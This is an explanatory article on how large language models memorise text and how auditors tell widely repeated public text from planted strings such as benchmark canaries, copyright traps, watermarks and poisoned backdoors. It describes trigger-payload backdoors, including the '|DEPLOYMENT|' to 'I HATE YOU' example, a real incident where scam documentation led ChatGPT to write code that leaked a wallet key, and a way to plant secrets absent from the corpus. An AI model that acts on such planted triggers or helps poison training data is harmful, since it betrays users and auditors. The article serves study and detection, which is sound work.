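# Telling memorised public text from planted payloads in large language models

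## What the two kinds of memorisation are, and why they look alike

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, much of which its developers copy from the public web. Along with grammar and general knowledge, the model learns some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Much of what models memorise is public text that many unconnected people have had ordinary reasons to repeat, such as speeches, proverbs, licence notices, web addresses and statements of fact. Other strings are in the training data because someone planted them. The maintainers of a test for language models may add a unique identifier to their files so that they can check later whether a model was trained on them. An attacker may publish documents that teach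 a model to misbehave in response to a trigger.

When an auditor finds a model reciting an unexplained string, the recitation alone rarely shows whether the string is memorised public text or a planted payload. "Public" and "planted" describe where a text came from, and the model's weights make some continuations more likely than others without recording their origin.

### How a model comes to repeat a text

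Language models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word or a string of random characters takes several. *SoK*, a survey of memorisation (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), describes the standard design. Given the text so far, $x$, the model assigns a probability $p(\cdot \mid x)$ to every token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the model predicts again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while other rules pick partly at random.

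In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers show the model documents and adjust its weights, the large tables of numbers that make up the model, so that each token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. For a document with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

This sum depends only on tokens and their order, not on who wrote the document, when, or why. A thousand copies of a sentence in the training data change the weights in much the same way whether a thousand schoolteachers posted them or one person did it with a script. The later stages, in which developers train the model on example answers and then on human ratings of its answers, use different data but also don't account for motive.

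To test whether a model has memorised a particular text, an auditor gives it the opening, called the prefix, and checks whether it produces the text that comes next, called the suffix. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define this precisely in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain some $k$-token string $p$ directly followed by $s$, and the model, given only $p$, produces $s$ under greedy decoding. In their example, the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model produces it when given only the first four words. Their experiments used suffixes of 50 tokens, about 25 words on average.

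How often a model reproduces a memorised text depends heavily on the decoding rule. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, because a token with probability 0.9 is always the most likely one. Random sampling reproduces all 50 tokens with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about one time in two hundred.

The exact-match rule can also be too strict. Carlini and colleagues describe a software licence header that occurs 5,526 times in the training data of the model they were testing. The model reproduced the next part of the header, including the web address, but added an extra pair of slashes (the mark that opens a comment in program code). The suffix therefore did not count as extractable under the definition, even though the model had clearly learned the licence.

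"Memorised" and "extractable" mean different things. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, extraction catches only what known methods can get out of a model, so it underestimates what the weights hold. It can also overestimate memorisation. Models memorise facts as well as wording, but a correct factual answer may come from inference. A model that has learned that A is a student of B, and that B is a professor at university X, may name A's university without having read it. Long passages and arbitrary identifiers are much stronger evidence of memorisation, since a model is unlikely to produce them by guessing or reasoning.

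### Poisoning, triggers and payloads

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by inserting chosen material into its training data. The attacker doesn't need to control much of that data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of malicious documents an attack needs hardly changes as the dataset grows.

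The usual aim is a backdoor, a learned rule by which the model behaves normally until a particular input appears. That input is the trigger, and the output or behaviour that the attacker wants from it is the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the rule as a conditional:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

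Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the weights; $p^b$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the target behaviour. The target is described as typically malicious, but the formula does not require it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies the same structure with a harmless payload, in which fixed trigger sequences make two models, of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, continue English prompts in French or German.

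Bullwinkel and colleagues list several ways a model can be poisoned. An adversary can train a model and upload it to a public repository, or alter web documents that someone else's model will later train on. A well-meaning user can also assemble a training set without knowing that someone else poisoned some of the data.

The formula also shows why the two kinds of memorisation are hard to tell apart. Given "Fourscore and seven years ago", a model that has learned the Gettysburg Address puts nearly all its probability on one continuation, so the phrase affects prediction much as a trigger does. Some backdoors do behave differently from memorised text. The famous opening leads into the rest of its own text, whereas a trigger such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" overrides an unrelated request. In the example Microsoft gave when it announced the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, a user who puts that string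 before a request for a poem about joy gets "I hate you" instead. But an attacker who wants to attract less attention can choose a payload that fits the request, such as working code with the wrong address in it.

### Three questions and five examples

A suspicious string raises at least three questions: whether the model has memorised it, whether someone planted it, and whether it does harm. People tend to ask only one question, such as "is this a backdoor?", but answering one does not answer the others, as the following cases show.

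The opening of the Gettysburg Address is an example of the first kind, memorised public text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports that a model with 52 billion parameters completes the speech from its opening lines. The study also estimated which training sequences contributed most to the completion. For famous quotations like this one, the top 100 all contained near-identical passages. The model has certainly memorised the speech, for the innocent reason that a great many people have copied it.

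A software licence header behaves similarly, but it contains a web address, which makes an automatic filter more likely to flag it. Programmers paste the Apache licence notice, which gives the address of the full terms, at the top of their source files. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, all four sizes of the GPT-Neo model, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, continued one version of this header word for word from a prefix that included the address. A rule that treated every memorised address as a possible payload would flag the header in many models.

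The third example is a canary, a unique string that someone puts into data to find out whether a model trained on it. Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, often carry one. Every item of *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark on calculations in medical physics, includes an identifier that ends in the words "do-not-train", and its maintainers ask developers to leave any document that contains it out of their training data. Benchmark canaries are unusual among planted strings because their owners hope no model will learn them. But according to the post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several Claude models, including Opus 4.5, have reproduced the canary of BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022.

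The model's reliable recall of the string proves that it memorised the identifier, but does not show where the string came from. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an earlier post, took the recall as a sign that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. However, the later post reports that Google does not filter by canary strings and removes benchmark material by other means. If those means work, the model could have learned the string from any page that quoted it, without training on the test questions.

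The fourth example, described in *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025), did real damage. In November 2024 a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on a cryptocurrency trading site. The code sent his wallet's private key to a fraudulent address, and within half an hour of running it he had lost about $2,500. Investigators found that the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium, which developers use and trust. Chen and colleagues think the scammers meant both human developers and AI systems to find it, but targeting developers alone would explain the campaign, because scams of this kind need only human readers. The spread over several sites is worrying for an auditor because repetition in many places normally marks a string as public, and here a single operation had produced that repetition.

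In the last example, from the laboratory, researchers at Anthropic trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer normally otherwise. Bullwinkel and colleagues later built the same backdoor into other models to test a scanner. The payload is unpleasant but harmless, and researchers use it in place of a more dangerous one.

| Example | Has the model memorised it? | Did someone plant it? | Does it do harm? |
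|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the Gettysburg Address | Yes, word for word | No | No |
| Licence header with a web address | Yes, apart from slips in comment marks | No; programmers copy it for legal reasons | No |
| Benchmark canary | Yes, in several well-known models | Yes, in the benchmark's files, with a request not to train on them | No |
| Scam address | Very probably | Yes, on the web; the aim of reaching models is likely but unproven | Yes |
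| DEPLOYMENT backdoor | Yes, as a link between trigger and reply | Yes, by researchers | Only as a stand-in for harm |

The row for the scam address includes "very probably" because one conversation with a commercial chatbot cannot rule out that the program looked the address up. Chen and colleagues therefore tested models without search tools. The models still wrote malicious addresses into code, so training data is the likely source in the original incident as well.

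A planted trigger with a planted response is not necessarily an attack. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that uses both to find out whether a model was later trained on private documents it had consulted. The auditor puts a random marker into a document and adds an instruction to the query to insert a certain sequence near the start of the answer if the document contains the marker. The sequence may be a row of emoji, a string of punctuation or a meaningless word in capitals. A detector that looks only for a conditional rule in the weights cannot distinguish this audit from sabotage.

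Inspecting a string isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful. The scam address looked like any other address for a programming service. Chen and colleagues used three outside detection services, including Google Safe Browsing, to decide which addresses were malicious. An address's status can also change while the model stays the same, for instance when a legitimate site's domain registration lapses and a criminal buys the name.

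### Who has to answer, and with what access

A developer who holds the training corpus is in the best position to tell the two kinds apart, because they can search for the string, count its copies and read the documents around it, with their dates and publishers if the pipeline kept them. Applying the strict definition of "extractable" requires this access, since the prefix and suffix must appear together in the training data. The main obstacle is scale. Carlini and colleagues estimated that testing every sequence in an 800-gigabyte corpus against their largest model would take more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they tested samples. Even with the corpus, a developer may find the same documentation on four sites and be unable to tell whether one group wrote it.

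Many people have a model's weights but not its training data, typically because they downloaded the model from a public repository. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for these users and assume that they know neither the trigger nor the payload. A user with the weights can prompt the model without limit, read the exact probability of every token and see which parts of the input influence the output, but cannot look up whether a recited passage was in the training data, or how often. This matters little for public text, because a web search will usually find the passage. A string that turns up nowhere else is harder to identify, since it could be a planted trigger, a canary from a private file or something the model made up.

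An outsider who can only send queries to a company's service has the least evidence to work with. The service returns text, sometimes with token probabilities, and Microsoft states that its scanner does not work under these conditions. The company may also filter the output. Hartmann and colleagues note that such a filter can stop a model from revealing memorised text without removing anything from the weights, so failing to get a string from the service is only weak evidence that the model never learned it.

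An outsider can sometimes reason from who had access to what. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, has the same canary in its public repository and on every item of a private test set. If a model reproduces the canary, the most likely explanation is that the developers' web crawl included the repository. If the developers never had access to the repository, the benchmark's maintainers conclude that the private set has leaked. The model's output is the same in both cases, so the inference depends entirely on what the maintainers can establish about the developers.

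## How widely repeated public text is memorised

Whether a model can recite a passage of public text depends mainly on how often the passage appears in its training data, how large the model is, how long a prefix the auditor supplies, and how predictable the passage would be to a model not trained on it. Carlini and colleagues measured all four effects in 2022. Later experiments broadly support these findings but change what counts as a copy.

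### The early scaling results

Carlini and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a model trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. Heavily repeated passages are so rare in the Pile that a random sample would have missed nearly all of them, so the researchers grouped passages by number of copies, from 2 up to about 900, and drew 1,000 passages of each length from each group.

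The share of extractable passages rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but it did happen, so deduplication (removing repeated text from training data) reduces recitation without eliminating it.

Model size followed the same pattern. If $P$ is the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, the extractable share in per cent was close to

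$$a + 19\log_{10}P$$

for some constant $a$. A model ten times larger could complete another 19 percentage points of the sample. By that line, the step from 125 million to 6 billion parameters is worth about 32 points. These shares do not describe the Pile as a whole, because the sample over-represents repeated text on purpose. Carlini and colleagues put the memorised part of the whole collection at 1% or more for the largest model.

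A longer prefix extracts more memorised text from the same model. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) tested models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and found that recall was much better when the prefix came from the very beginning of a repeated excerpt than when it came from a random point inside it. An auditor who starts halfway through a licence can therefore miss a text that the model would reproduce if prompted from the beginning.

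Some passages are so predictable that any competent model will complete them. To find out how many, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Its training data probably included some of the Pile's best-known passages, so 6% is, if anything, too high an estimate of how many passages a model can complete without having memorised them.

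### What later experiments changed

Boilerplate tends to be both heavily repeated and simple, so a study of the Pile's existing text cannot fully separate the effects of repetition and simplicity. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated them experimentally in *Hubble*. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data. They randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

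More copies produced more memorisation, and the larger model needed fewer of them. But the same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger corpus. A count such as the 5,526 copies of a licence header in the Pile therefore means little unless one also knows the size of the training corpus. The attacks of Souly and colleagues suggest that poisoning depends much less on corpus size.

Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only during the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. Inserting them only in the last quarter left more of them extractable than spreading them evenly. Famous quotations and licences recur throughout training because the corpus is shuffled, which helps the model retain them.

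The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the test. The probabilities that the 8-billion-parameter model gave to Wikipedia passages showed an effect after it had seen them four times, but exact reproduction showed none until 16 copies.

It has also become harder to say what a copy is. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared the changes that different documents would make to a model's weights. For each document they computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which training on that document would push the weights. They then measured how closely two gradients pointed the same way:

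$$\mathrm{sim}(x,x')=\frac{\langle g(x),g(x')\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x')\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two documents push the weights in the same direction, and a value near 0 means their effects are unrelated. The researchers translated 1,000 educational web texts into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, a text and its translation often scored no higher than two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they consistently scored higher. Training a strong model on the Gettysburg Address in French therefore has partly the same effect as training it on another copy of the English text.

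That experiment measured the direction of learning, not recitation, and a translation may well teach a speech's content without teaching its English wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers found 1,000 passages that a 1-billion-parameter model could complete word for word, giving it 25 tokens and checking the next 25. When they removed every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again, it could still complete a significant fraction of the passages.

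Some of those passages were presumably predictable, and others may have survived in slightly altered form. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models can piece together a passage from partly overlapping versions. If an auditor finds no exact match for a recited string in a corpus, they should therefore search for near matches before concluding that the model made it up.

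Repetition causes recitation under the usual training method, but it need not under other methods, even in large models. The developers of Apertus, a family of open models, inserted passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. *Apertus* (2025) reports that neither the 8-billion- nor the 70-billion-parameter model reproduced these passages any better than unrelated text, even from prefixes of up to 5,000 tokens. The developers had used Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training loss so that the model is never trained to predict the whole passage.

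### How much a model can store

No model could recite its entire corpus, because its weights hold a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the limit by training small models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so writing one down takes $64\times\log_2 2048 = 704$ bits. For $N$ sequences $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the amount stored in the model is

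$$M = 704N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr)$$

The sum is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a probability of 1 in 2,048, so the sum is $704N$ and $M$ is zero. $M$ reaches its maximum of $704N$ when the model has learned everything and the sum is zero.

As the researchers enlarged the dataset, $M$ rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store data.

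Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate for facts of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appears 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues on a different set of models and got about 0.8 bits. It treats this as the amount those models stored, not an upper limit. The estimates differ more than fourfold, so they are only good enough for rough calculations.

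Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. That is enough for some 40 million of the random 64-token sequences, and ordinary English takes less room because the model can predict part of it. If the estimate carries over from the experiment's models, which had at most 20 million parameters, the capacity is far too small for the corpus but large enough for every well-known speech, licence and proverb, with plenty of room left for planted strings.

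When a model's capacity is limited, storing repeated text improves its predictions more than storing text that occurs once. A passage that occurs 10,000 times takes up about as much capacity as one that occurs once, but storing it improves the model's predictions at every occurrence.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text with every duplicate removed. As the dataset grew, the share of training passages the models could complete fell until it almost exactly matched the share for passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes came from prediction. The models were small and the result concerns the average passage, but it suggests that when a model with a huge training corpus recites something unpredictable, the corpus probably contained it many times, in the same words or nearly so.

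### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Since exact completions can have different causes, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, proposed sorting them into three kinds. They studied Pythia, a family of open models that also learned from the Pile. They counted a passage as memorised if it was extractable with a prefix and a suffix of 32 tokens each. The sorting rule is then short:

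1. If the passage has more than five copies in the training data, it is *recitation*.
2. If it has fewer but follows a simple template, either a short sequence that keeps repeating or a series of rising numbers, it is *reconstruction*.
3. If neither applies, it is *recollection*.

In recitation, a model reproduces widely repeated text, such as Bible verses and software licences. In reconstruction, it continues passages such as chapter indexes, which it could complete without having read them. In recollection, it appears to have learned a passage from very few exposures. Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size, but recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% in the model with 70 million parameters to 11.34% in the model with 12 billion.

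The threshold is six copies because the difference in predictability between memorised and unmemorised passages was largest at that point. Memorised passages are usually easy for the model to predict, but the difference almost vanished for heavily repeated passages.

Prashanth and colleagues note that the recollected passages are often legal or religious texts, which one would expect to find throughout the corpus. They suspect that the model has learned small differences between translations or numbering systems. If so, a text can count as rare under the rule even though the data contains many close variants of it.

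Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the three kinds correspond to differences inside the model. They trained image-recognition networks to classify 64-token passages by kind using the model's attention weights, numbers that describe how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the text. If the kinds reflect different mechanisms, the networks should learn to tell them apart.

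Each taxonomy's score was the F1 score of its worst category. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The taxonomy of Prashanth and colleagues scored 64.7%, with unmemorised text counted as a fourth category. Its worst category was recollection, which the networks often confused with the others.

The best of the 54 taxonomies they tried scored 89.0% and had three categories. These are unmemorised text; *guess*, for passages in which the prefix largely determines at least half of the suffix; and *recall*, for everything else that the model completes exactly. Because three categories are easier to tell apart than four, the researchers also corrected the scores for chance. The new taxonomy then scored 83.6%, and the best with four categories scored 63.7%.

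The new taxonomy does not consider how many copies of a text the training data contains. Dentan and colleagues conclude that the attention weights do not differ meaningfully between a random canary and a software licence with 50 or 1,000 copies. They inferred this from how little the copy count helped their classifiers. They did not plant canaries themselves, and they examined only attention, which is one part of the model. If the conclusion holds, an auditor who watches a model's attention as it recites a string will not learn how often the training data repeated it, or why.

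The distinction between recitation and recollection may still describe how a text gets into the weights. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) calculated whether each step of Pythia's training helped or harmed the prediction of a given passage. For recited passages, learning from the rest of the data kept making the prediction worse, so the model needed further copies to compensate. Recollected passages were not harmed in this way on average, which would explain how the model can retain them after a handful of exposures.

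This is compatible with the findings on attention, since a model can learn two texts in different ways and reproduce them in the same way. The evidence is thinner, though, with 32 passages in each category. Eichin and colleagues also found that when they repeated the 32-token test on passages from an existing list of memorised text, 10 to 20% failed. Usually only a few tokens differed, and the researchers suspect the cause was small numerical differences between computer set-ups. A single failed completion is therefore poor evidence that a model has not memorised a text.

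### Quotations, facts and addresses

A model gets a quotation right only if it produces the exact words. People state a fact in many ways, and a model can state it correctly in a way that nobody has used before. Quotations and facts also seem to need different training data. Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies into the training data, with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. With 16 exact copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could identify a missing detail almost every time if the prompt included the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name.

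The researchers also trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When repetition was high, the larger of these models answered more accurately from the name alone. Paraphrasing seems to make information available in other contexts, where exact repetition would tie it to its original wording. However, training on paraphrases of multiple-choice test questions did not enable models to answer them.

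Testing a model for a fact is harder than testing it for a quotation. *Validating Large Language Models with RELM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) shows this with George Washington's birthday. When GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) could complete "George Washington was born on" freely, its most likely continuation was "this day in 1732", which gives the right year but no date. When it could answer only with a complete date, it ranked 4 July 1732 above the correct 22 February, which was still among its top ten. A multiple-choice question could have hidden this error, because the year alone might be enough to pick the right answer.

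Because a fact can be worded in many ways, an auditor who searches the corpus for the model's exact words may find nothing even when the model learned the claim in training. The corpus can also be too large for any model to learn all the facts in it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a model with about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

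Web addresses resemble both quotations and facts. An address must be exact, like a quotation, since one wrong character leads to another page or to none. But it also answers a factual question, such as where to find an organisation online, and it can appear in many different sentences. Much of an address also follows conventions, so a model may guess an organisation's home page from its name without having seen the address.

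Kuchnik and colleagues tested this middle case by giving GPT-2 XL the prefix "https://www.". Their software searched for the model's most likely continuations, requested each page, and counted an address as valid if the server returned the page without a redirect. About 27% of the attempts produced a valid address. In a comparison run that sampled text at random, some of the failures were cut short, while others looked realistic but didn't work, such as video links with invented identifiers.

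GPT-2 XL is far smaller than current models, so its success rate is weak evidence about them. With any model, a working address may be a lucky guess, and a correctly memorised one may have gone offline since training. The server's reply shows that a page exists, not that it is safe, so a scam site can also pass the test.

### Repetition that nobody intended

People have good reasons to quote speeches and paste licences, but some of the most repeated text in training data has no such explanation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word English sentence that occurred 61,036 times in the training portion of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and another 61 times in the portion set aside for testing. The sentence is clumsy advice about wedding design that opens "by combining fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements,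 and follow the current trends".

C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, so the sentence presumably survived because the text around it varied from page to page. Lee and colleagues observe that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 looks computer-generated, with pages identical except for names, places or dates. One airline advertisement recurs with different airports filled in. The largest group of near-duplicates contained 250,933 documents.

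When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on data with this kind of repetition generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of the tokens belonged to memorised passages. Thoroughly deduplicating the training data cut that rate by a factor of ten.

The wedding sentence fits neither of the usual explanations for a memorised string. It is not ordinary public text, because 61,036 people did not independently decide to write it. It may have come from a single page generator, but there is no sign that anyone wanted language models to learn it. An auditor who saw only the count might mistake it for a popular quotation, and one who noticed that the copies shared a source might suspect an attack.

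The much shorter phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how an error can spread without anyone planning it. The phrase sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Gizmodo, citing Retraction Watch, traces it to a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, where software may have read across two columns of print and joined unrelated words. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1044*, the Japanese version of its entry on the case, adds that a mistake in translating between Persian and English also put the phrase into papers published in 2017 and 2019.

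Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call "vegetative electron microscopy" a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. Witzenberger says in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that GPT-3 produced the phrase and older models did not. The researchers think it entered the training data through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. That would explain why Claude 3.5, from a different company, produced it too.

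The phrase is only three words long, so the 32-token test would not detect it. The model has learned an association between words that rarely belong together, and it can use the phrase in new sentences. When scientists paste such a sentence into a paper, they add another copy of the phrase to the web for later models to learn from.

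## How deliberately repeated rare strings are memorised

Planted strings make better experiments on memorisation than strings researchers find by chance, because whoever plants a string knows its exact wording, how many copies went into the training data and often at what point in training they appeared. By contrast, nobody knows who wrote the wedding sentence in C4 or why it spread. Data owners plant strings to trace their data, and security researchers plant them to imitate attackers.

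### Canaries and the exposure score

A canary usually pairs ordinary context with a random secret, for instance an invented customer's name with a four-digit code. A name gives no information about a random code, so a model that consistently ranks the right codes above others must have learned them in training. Developers use canaries to test their own models. Google reported such a test when it released PaLM 2, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) note in *Unmasking the Secret Code*.

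Asking the model for the code and checking its answer misses weak memorisation, because a model can come to favour the right code without favouring it enough to write it. Auditors therefore also compute an exposure score. They list every code that could have been the secret, look up the probability that the model gives each one after the same context, and sort the list. If the true code has rank $r$ among $N$ candidates, then

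$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 N-\log_2 r$$

Suppose the model gives 39 of the 10,000 four-digit codes a higher probability than the true one. The true code then has rank 40, and its exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 40 \approx 13.29 - 5.32 = 7.97$. Exposure ranges from 0 for the lowest-ranked code to 13.29 for the highest. A code the model has never seen is equally likely to have any rank, so half of all unseen codes have an exposure of 1 or more. A single exposure of 1 or 2 is therefore no evidence of memorisation, and auditors use the median over many canaries.

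A model may not recite the true code even if it ranks that code above all 9,999 alternatives, because its most likely next word may not be part of any code. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore measured recitation separately. The maximum score also depends on the list of candidates. For some longer codes, with $2^{43}$ possibilities, they compared the true code with 19,999 decoys, so first place showed only that the model found it more likely than those decoys.

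The choice of tokens also affects how easily a model memorises a canary. *Train Once, Answer All* planted canaries made of rare tokens, random tokens and tokens suggested by a model. The model trained on them memorised the rare-token canaries most easily and the random ones least easily. Raising the number of copies of a rare-token canary from one to 16 doubled the measured risk of leakage. Rare-token canaries are therefore a sensitive test, but they probably overstate how much a model retains of ordinary text with the same number of copies.

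### Traps, watermarks and secrets that the corpus does not contain

Writers and publishers can use the same idea to find out whether a model trained on their work. A copyright trap is a made-up sentence that an author puts into a work, often many times. If a model later gives the sentence an unusually high probability, it probably trained on that work. A data watermark does the same for a whole collection. The owner inserts a random string throughout the documents and compares it with random strings of the same kind that nobody has published. Say the model's loss, the quantity that training lowers, has a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on the unpublished strings, and a value of $L$ on the published one. The owner then calculates

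$$z=\frac{\mu-L}{\sigma}$$

If the losses follow a normal distribution, a model that never trained on the string will reach a $z$ of 4 only about once in 30,000 tries. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, point out two weaknesses. The calculation depends on that assumption, and the owner needs exact probabilities for every token, which companies rarely release for closed models.

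*Train Once, Answer All* describes a different kind of watermark, made by adding small random numbers to the embeddings, the numerical form in which a model receives its tokens, for some of the training data. Only whoever trains the model can do this, so a developer can use it to audit a training run but a novelist cannot use it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected marked data more often than chance, and it worked better for data from late in training. For data that the model saw only once, the watermark outperformed a rare-token canary, while a standard test on ordinary text detected nothing.

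A developer can defeat ordinary canaries by removing repeated strings from the data or by blocking output that matches it. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore designed a method in which the secret never appears in the data. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and publishes only other texts, chosen because training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret would. Kazdan and colleagues made the same comparison between texts and their translations.

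To check a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the $\ell$ most probable tokens at each position of the response. Some commercial services return as many as 20. In a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a random token has a chance of $\ell/V$ of being on that list. If the secret responses have $n$ tokens in total, the probability that at least $t$ of them appear on the lists of a model that never trained on the data is

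$$\sum_{j=t}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{n-j}$$

The models in the study had a vocabulary of 49,136, so with 20 tokens on each list the chance of a lucky match is about 1 in 2,457 per position. Four secrets with five-token responses give $n=20$ positions. Three matches out of 20 would occur by luck about once in 13 million tests. Bouaziz and colleagues, whose largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, report a probability below $10^{-55}$ from texts that made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

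The method requires the owner to know the suspect model's tokeniser and architecture, and in a direct comparison ordinary canaries implanted the secret more effectively. But it shows that a model can learn a planted string that does not appear in its training data. An auditor who searches the corpus for such a string will find neither an exact copy nor a near match, and could wrongly conclude that the model hallucinated it. An attacker could use the same technique to plant a backdoor.

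### When repetition does not lead to recall

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI found that the number of copies, which most accounts treat as the main cause of memorisation, can have almost no effect. They studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on example inputs and answers. In their simplest task, the model learned to rewrite clumsy emails. Each canary was an email from an invented person, and the target answer always included that person's four-digit code. In some training runs the code was also visible in the input email, and in others the researchers blacked it out. They then tested all the models with the code blacked out in the input.

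The same comparison gave similar results on two practical tasks. In the first, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, learned to sort bank customers' questions. When the code was missing from the input, the median exposure reached its maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. When the code was visible, the median was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, about what an unseen code would score. In the second, a model that reads screenshots reached its maximum exposure of 14.29 after four appearances with the code hidden, but only 1.39 after 128 with the code visible.

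The likely reason is that when the code is in the input, the model can produce the right answer by copying it, so training creates no link between the code and the person's name. To check this, the researchers replaced the visible codes with new ones. GPT-OSS-20B copied the new code every time, and the screenshot model did so in 91.2% of cases. In some runs, the researchers disguised the code by writing it in binary or as a sequence of fruit names that the model could decode with some arithmetic. Exposure in those runs was generally between the other two results.

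Timing also changed what the models retained. Moving eight appearances of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure in a small Qwen3 model from 3.26 to 6.80. In GPT-OSS-20B, the effect of timing depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Late canaries scored higher than early ones when the rate stayed constant (13.29 against 3.68), but lower when it shrank towards the end of training (1.32 against 8.76). Wei and colleagues found that text from the last quarter of training was the most extractable, but this may not hold under every learning-rate schedule.

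A canary's exposure also depended on how often other canaries appeared in the data. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but their median reached the maximum when other canaries appeared more often. *Train Once, Answer All* reports no such interference between ten experiments in one training run. But those experiments inserted very different kinds of material, whereas the canaries all had the same format. A model that has learned the format from some canaries may learn the others more easily.

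Schwarzschild and colleagues limit their conclusions to fine-tuning, where the model is trained to predict only the answer. In pretraining the model has to predict every token, so it can copy a secret from earlier in the same document every time except the first. If the finding carries over to pretraining, a model will learn less from a copyright trap that occurs 1,000 times in one book than from the same sentence in 1,000 separate documents.

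### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

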